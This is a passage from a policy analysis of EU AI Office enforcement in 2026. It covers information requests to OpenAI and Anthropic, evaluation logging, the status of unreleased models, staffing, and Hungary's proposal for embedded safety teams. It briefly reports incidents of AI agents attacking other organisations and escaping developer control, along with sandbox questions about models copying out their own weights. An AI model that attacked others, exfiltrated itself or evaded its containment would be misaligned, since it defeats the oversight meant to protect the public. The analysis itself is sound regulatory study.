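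| Physical security of data centres | Contracts, inspection records and outside reviews | Whether the guards and locks work |
| Staff vetting | The vetting policy and records of completed checks | The quality of the checks, and files that employment or privacy law protects |

The AI Office can therefore test some of the technical protections itself, but it cannot visit to check guards, locks and staff vetting, so for those it must rely mostly on documents and outside reviews. This makes the Code's weak rule on outside reviews more damaging.

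Interviews with company staff might help the Commission's investigations. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission reserves the right to conduct them. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews, but providers have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute thinks breaching that duty can probably lead to a fine. A company might still refuse to make a particular engineer available, or send a lawyer instead.

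The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must look at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but people who know how to protect model weights often learned how by working for the companies that own them. Christoph said that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, even without considering security.

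An evaluation can also create a security risk. The implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track the evaluators' access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. CCIA Europe objected to a similar power in the draft, arguing that it conflicts with the duty in Article 55(1)(d) to protect the model.

The Commission has a good reason to want this power, because a provider that can watch the tests could work out what the evaluators are looking for and adjust the model or its answers. Turning off the logs does little harm when the evaluators only send questions through an API, but it would be a mistake when they have access to the weights, because a thief who stole an evaluator's password could copy the model without leaving a record. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that would keep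 the evaluation confidential without turning off the logs. Another option would be to give the logs to an independent custodian until the evaluation is over.

CCIA Europe also wanted strict security requirements for the experts. Under the final text, before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols, and the expert must commit to maintaining appropriate ones. The regulation does not specify how strong these protocols must be. If evaluators held a copy of the weights, a thief would attack whichever copy was less well protected, so the AI Office should require security from its experts at least as strong as it requires from the provider. It could avoid most of this problem by testing on the provider's own systems.

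### Models that are still in testing

Most of the models involved in the summer's incidents were still in testing, and whether the Commission's powers cover such models is disputed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a provider's obligations apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, so on the Commission's view the security duty begins months before anyone outside the company can use the model.

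Lawyers point out that the Act mostly regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply before release. The Future of Life Institute's guide likewise says the Act covers providers only if they place their model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*). Recital 97 adds that a provider must comply once it places such a model on the market (gdpr.blog.hu, *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7*, 2024).

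News reports disagree about whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that it can. The New York Times reported that the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Both reports present the question as settled, but no court has decided it.

The Commission's reading has support elsewhere in the Act. The duty to notify the Commission about a model often arises before training ends, which would be strange if the Act did not apply to models before launch. Under Recital 115, protection should cover the entire lifecycle, though only "if appropriate". Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so it may not cover an unreleased model that a company's staff use every day to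 write ordinary software.

The lawyers have the better argument about a model that never reaches the market, since the Act's scope and its definition both support them. For a model that does reach the market, a middle reading seems best, in which the provider has to answer for how it protected the model from the start of training onward. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and the company releases the model in June. On this reading, the Commission can ask in July whether the protection in March was adequate. If the company cancels the release, it may never have to answer, even though the thieves still have the weights.

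Most companies would not give up a valuable model to avoid a fine, but they could abandon one version and release another. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in Soares's article that providers can say they have shut down a model and are using a different one.

Signatories would look inconsistent if they argued that the duty begins at launch, given what they promised in the Code. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not the Code, and a signatory could argue that it had volunteered to do more than the law requires. The measures in Article 93 are also a poor fit for unreleased models, because a company cannot withdraw a product it has not launched. The interim power to keep a model off the market would fit better, if the courts uphold it.

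### Staff and expertise

Reports from the summer of 2026 gave similar numbers for the AI Office's enforcement staff but attached them to different teams. Stan reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) has the most detailed figures, from a Commission official who counted 145 staff in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The reports of 35 and 36 people probably each describe one of these two teams, which together have 72 people.

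McNeil reported that the office was expanding by 38 people. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the 2027 EU budget. They would therefore not have helped much in the first months of enforcement.

If seven signatories have models with systemic risk, 72 people is about ten for each, but the two teams also have other work, and the AI safety team has to cover biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation as well as security. The published figures don't show how many of the staff have secured a data centre or investigated a theft. Christoph cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

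The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler noted, but one adviser cannot make up for a shortage of security engineers. The companies the office supervises can usually pay such engineers far more than it can. Touzet recommended that the office concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which seems right for security, since those models are the most worth stealing.

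Staff numbers matter because they affect how likely a company thinks a fine is. Suppose the provider with a turnover of €40 billion could fix its security for €100 million, and expects a 5% chance of the maximum fine of €1.2 billion if it does not. Its expected fine is €60 million, so the fine alone would not justify the spending. At a 10% chance, the expected fine rises to €120 million, which would justify it. A few more investigators who understood security could therefore raise the expected fine as much as doubling the maximum would. Most companies also have commercial reasons to protect their weights, however.

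### Political pressure

Six of the seven signatories likely to have models with systemic risk are American. This makes the most severe steps awkward for the Commission, because restricting one of these models would take it away from European companies that use it and could provoke the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported.

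The fine is also evidence that the Commission will act against a large American company when it expects such a reaction. But Google could pay the fine without withdrawing any service from Europe, so it is weak evidence of whether the Commission would take a leading AI model off the market. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarised, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage.

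Others think the Commission already has enough legal power. One of its spokespeople said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, largely agreed about the law, pointing out that the AI Office can get access to models, have them evaluated independently, require risks to be reduced and ultimately restrict or recall a model. He told Soares that the office needed political backing, resources and technical expertise. But Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

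Benifei is mostly right about models on the market. The Commission can demand documents, test some of the protections from inside and impose a large fine. Those powers are enough to put pressure on a provider with poor security. He is less convincing about unreleased models and physical security, because more staff would not settle what the law allows there.

Before the powers began, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years. The Digital Services Act gives some idea of the likely pace. Christoph noted that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms early on, but none led to a fine in the first year. He also noted that the team behind the Act had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

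Security may be one of the easier subjects for the EU to confront an American company about. The US government has its own reasons to keep the weights of leading models away from foreign states and criminals, so it would find it hard to object if the EU ordered a company to guard them better. It could more plausibly object if the company had to describe its defences to officials in Brussels or give them access to the weights.

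## The first formal information requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. It titled each one "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them more complex than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

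Two days later, commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv what the office had asked the most advanced developers. On security, it asked whether they had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they would stop people or an AI from stealing one. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models' use after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reported.

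These questions cover much of Commitment 6 and go further than the Code on sandboxes, which it requires only to stop a model from copying out its own weights. The questions about outside evaluators, however, seem to concern tests of a model's capabilities rather than security reviews. If the office did not also ask about outside security reviews, it left out the area where the Code is weakest.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, it contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. News reports sometimes give 30 as the total for all the requests. The Commission has not published how many companies had to answer the security questions, but the number is probably much smaller, because few providers have models with systemic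 risk.

### What a simple request obliges a company to do

Other EU laws also use the term "simple request". Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask a platform for information by simple request or by formal decision. The platform can be fined for a false answer in both cases, but it can be fined for not answering only after a formal decision.

Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between the two kinds of request. It requires every request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. On the wording of the Act, a company that ignored the August request therefore already risked a fine. But Euractiv reported that the Commission would first send a second request, and that a company would face a fine for not answering that one. The AI Office seems to be following the practice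 under the Digital Services Act, though the AI Act may not require the extra step.

Starting with a simple request makes sense because most companies will probably answer it, and a formal decision gives the company something to challenge in court. But a company can gain some weeks by waiting for the second request.

Answering carelessly is riskier than answering late, because the Commission can fine a company for a negligently incomplete answer without first sending another request.

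A company may also be able to refuse to answer some questions. In competition cases, the EU courts let companies decline questions that would force them to admit a breach, but not questions about facts. If the courts apply the same rule here, the AI Office can ask how many people have access to a model's weights, but it cannot make the company say whether that number is too high to be "adequate".

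### Who received the requests

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In an October interview with a network of European news agencies, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*.

| Provider | Signed the safety and security chapter | Received a request |
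|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Several Chinese companies, not named | No major Chinese developer has signed | Yes, on subjects not made public |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, xAI | Yes | Not known |
| Meta | No | Not known |

Signing the Code clearly did not exempt a company from formal questions. The Commission had promised signatories only that they could expect fewer, and nobody outside the Commission can check whether they received fewer without knowing how many questions each company had to answer. The AI Office may even have asked the Chinese companies only about copyright.

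Virkkunen gave a different reason for the choice of recipients. She told Euractiv that some providers had not received the request for information because the AI Office had already had very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. By her account, a company avoids a formal request if it has already talked enough with the regulator. Signing the Code helps indirectly, since the office offered signatories close cooperation in the first year, but a non-signatory that answered informal questions fully might be just as likely to avoid a request.

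OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit this explanation easily, because both had signed the code and were in contact with the office. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that they had also already handed over documents about the summer's incidents, which the office judged insufficient. If that is right, the office treated them as it would treat any company whose informal answers fell short. Virkkunen's interview confirms that the two companies received requests, but only Euronews reports that their earlier documents were inadequate. It is also unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or followed it.

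As signatories, both companies should also have described their security in Model Reports for their newer models. The office may have found those reports thin, or it may have had no particular complaint and wanted the same facts in a formal answer, where a false statement more clearly risks a fine. Detailed questions about particular controls would suggest that the office had read the reports and found gaps, while a general questionnaire would suggest that it was starting from the beginning.

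Meta is the most useful company to watch, because it is the one large Western developer that refused to sign. If it received the same security questions as OpenAI, refusing has done it little harm so far. If it received none, the Commission did not act on its warning that non-signatories would face more questions, in the case where that warning mattered most. Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none immediately replied.

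### What followed

The Commission's public language became much harsher in September. On the 11th, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although a recall can only apply to models available there.

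Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a friendlier approach, telling members of the European Parliament that she would invite the main developers to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported. Ayres and Braithwaite would accept a regulator that threatens and invites in the same week, but would object to the size of this threat. The AI Office had so far made only simple requests and had not tried evaluations, binding commitments or fines, so the threat of a recall was hard to believe.

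On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The European Commission says the panel also discussed how well people can monitor models and the possibility of self-improving AI systems. The panel has 60 members, and the Commission lists "provider cybersecurity" among their areas of expertise. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group that wrote the Code's security measures. The panel could alert the AI Office to a provider with poor security, but it is not known to have sent any alert.

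In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen mentioned the requests and said that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews described the Commission as investigating both companies, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word. However, a request for information does not open formal proceedings, and the Commission has not announced any.

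On 16 November, the AI Office reported on its enforcement work to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions the update but no new measure. It also reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, which suggests they were not yet confident that it would happen.

By early December 2026, 15 weeks after the AI Office sent the requests, no formal decision, compulsory evaluation, required measure or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model had become public. That is too soon to conclude that the office will not go further, since it has to read the answers, ask about gaps and consult the AI Board before it can evaluate a model for compliance. Some of the companies may also have privately promised improvements. But as far as other companies can see, the office has not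 yet had to respond to a poor answer from a large developer.

The office's small staff may be part of the reason. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* contrasts the size of the model evaluation unit with the more than 30 companies questioned. The comparison is a little unfair, since other teams can read the answers on copyright. For security, having enough staff who can recognise an evasive answer matters more than how many letters the office can send.

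### Access to Anthropic's Mythos model

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was waiting to use Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the models whose security the AI Office was asking about. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. ENISA gained access three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), published on 10 September.

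ENISA has an obvious use for such a model. In her remarks on the Commission's action plan for cybersecurity and AI, Virkkunen said that a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model needs only computing power to find one. Organisations with early access can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have a comparable tool, but European authorities started three months late.

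Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, so the powers cannot explain the offer. They may have made Anthropic quicker to honour it. Virkkunen had said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, and ENISA's access became public less than six weeks after the powers began.

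They would also have been the wrong legal tool. The AI Office can require access in order to evaluate a model, but ENISA wanted to find flaws in European software, which is not an evaluation of Anthropic's compliance. For the security duty, the delay matters mainly as a sign of how much European authorities still depend on a company's goodwill.

Anthropic chose not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it. But a few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but objects that the company is making choices that regulators should make.

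### Hungary's proposal for teams inside the laboratories

Hungary proposed in October that the EU stop relying on such choices. Its informal discussion paper suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would join the development and testing of the most advanced models. They would assess risks and could slow or halt the development of a model they considered dangerous. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, repeated the idea in Brussels on 1 December. He argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

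FAST would address two objections to the current powers. Its members would see models before release, when most of the summer's incidents happened and when the Act's reach is most disputed. They would also work on the premises. Someone who works in a laboratory for six months learns whether staff lock the server room and whether engineers share accounts, which a reply to a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal.

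The power to halt development would almost certainly need a new law. The Act lets the Commission restrict a model's presence on the EU market, but not order a company in California to stop a training run. The US government would also have to tolerate European officials having that authority, and it has already objected to much milder European measures. A team that could only observe and advise would be far easier to arrange because companies could agree to it voluntarily, but Hungary would then be relying on the kind of voluntary commitment that Tanács considers insufficient.

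Each team member would also be a new insider. Experts who could see unreleased weights or the methods behind them would be attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, and the company would have to vet people it had not chosen. A sensible version would give the team access to records, staff and test results, but to the weights only when a particular test required them.

The paper remains a suggestion from one member state, and the Commission is not known to have adopted it, but the AI Office has shown interest in something similar. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which presumably means evaluators working inside or alongside the company. It has also published a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose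 AI models*, on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need. Both documents concern model evaluations rather than security reviews.

### Giving the Code's open terms a firmer meaning

The AI Office can also make the Code stricter through how it interprets it. On 28 October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility. For the theft of model weights, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of security might own it, a separate risk team might support and monitor the head of security's work, and auditors might provide assurance that the arrangement is adequate.

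The report interprets the commitment much as a court would, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a duty should not demand more than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should be read so that it has some practical effect). The report compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into priorities for each measure, with a detailed checklist for the division of responsibilities.

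A checklist makes compliance easier to judge and makes it harder for a company to claim that it did not know what "clear responsibilities" meant. But the report isn't law, and it is framed as an answer to a research question, so a signatory could dispute whether it counts as the kind of official guidance that signatories agreed to follow.

The Commission is not known to have published anything comparable on Commitment 6, where it is needed more. The same method would help interpret "other expected threat actors" in Measure 6.1. The phrase literally covers whichever attackers the company expects, but because the measure already names criminals and insiders, states are the main ones left. If the developer of a leading model could write that it expects no state to attack, the phrase would have almost no effect, and *effet utile* counts against that reading. The surrounding text also supports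 including states, because it requires the company to consider its models' current and expected capabilities. Proportionality would exempt smaller providers whose models no state is likely to want.

The AI Office could publish that interpretation without amending the Code. Doing so would restore part of the third draft's duty to work towards SL4. A company would still choose its own defences, but it would have to explain how they would hold up against an attack by a state.

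The Code explicitly limits outside security reviews to companies whose internal expertise is inadequate, which leaves less room for interpretation. Commitment 8 still offers some help. If assurance has to come from people who do not manage the risk themselves, those people should decide whether the security team is good enough, rather than the team itself.

A revision of the Code could go further. The AI Office's first regular review is due by about summer 2027, but the Commission has announced neither a draft nor a change to the security measures. Martino Lena proposes that under the next version the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgements that science alone cannot settle. Companies would have to record what they decided at each point and on what principle. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though monitoring the model's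 reasoning had become harder and less reliable.

The list would suit the Security Goal well. One entry could be when a company starts to expect attacks by states, and the office could then compare the seven companies' answers. A company whose answer was much more lenient than its competitors' would have to explain why. However, the proposal would not make any company choose a stricter answer, and if all seven answers were equally lenient, the comparison would make them look reasonable.

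### Whether companies behaved differently

Some developers changed their practices after 2 August. OpenAI announced a faster system for reporting incidents, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and both companies gave the AI Office documents before it formally demanded them. None of these is a new protection for model weights, and no public evidence links any such protection adopted since August to the enforcement powers.

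The incidents explain these changes at least as well as European pressure does. Hugging Face, the other victims, customers and the press would have asked questions whatever the law said. Amodei's promise concerns a subject of the August requests, so European pressure is a possible cause, but Anthropic had just attracted criticism over access for British evaluators and had its own incidents to answer for. The incidents probably influenced Virkkunen's questions too, so the two causes are hard to separate even in principle.

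Companies without a publicly known incident would provide a better test. Mistral and Amazon face the same fines as OpenAI but have had less embarrassment to respond to, so if they tightened their security in the autumn of 2026, the enforcement powers would be the likelier reason. The protections a company chose would also help show its motive. A company worried about runaway agents would improve its sandboxes and watch outgoing traffic more closely. It would have no special reason to vet its staff again or count the copies of its weights, but a company preparing for questions about Article 55 would.

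Outsiders cannot see either kind of change, but they can check the response to the copyright requests, because some of these went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data. If most of the missing summaries appear within a few months, the simple request will have worked on companies that had ignored informal ones. That would be reasonable evidence that companies take the AI Office seriously, although publishing a summary is much cheaper than rebuilding a data centre.

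Both companies that Virkkunen named had publicly admitted that their models attacked other organisations. She also said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she allowed that such warnings may be marketing. The remark is sensible, but a lawyer at another developer might conclude from it that admitting less is safest. The AI Office should want to avoid this, and it can reduce the temptation by putting equally searching questions to companies that have disclosed nothing and saying publicly that it has done so.
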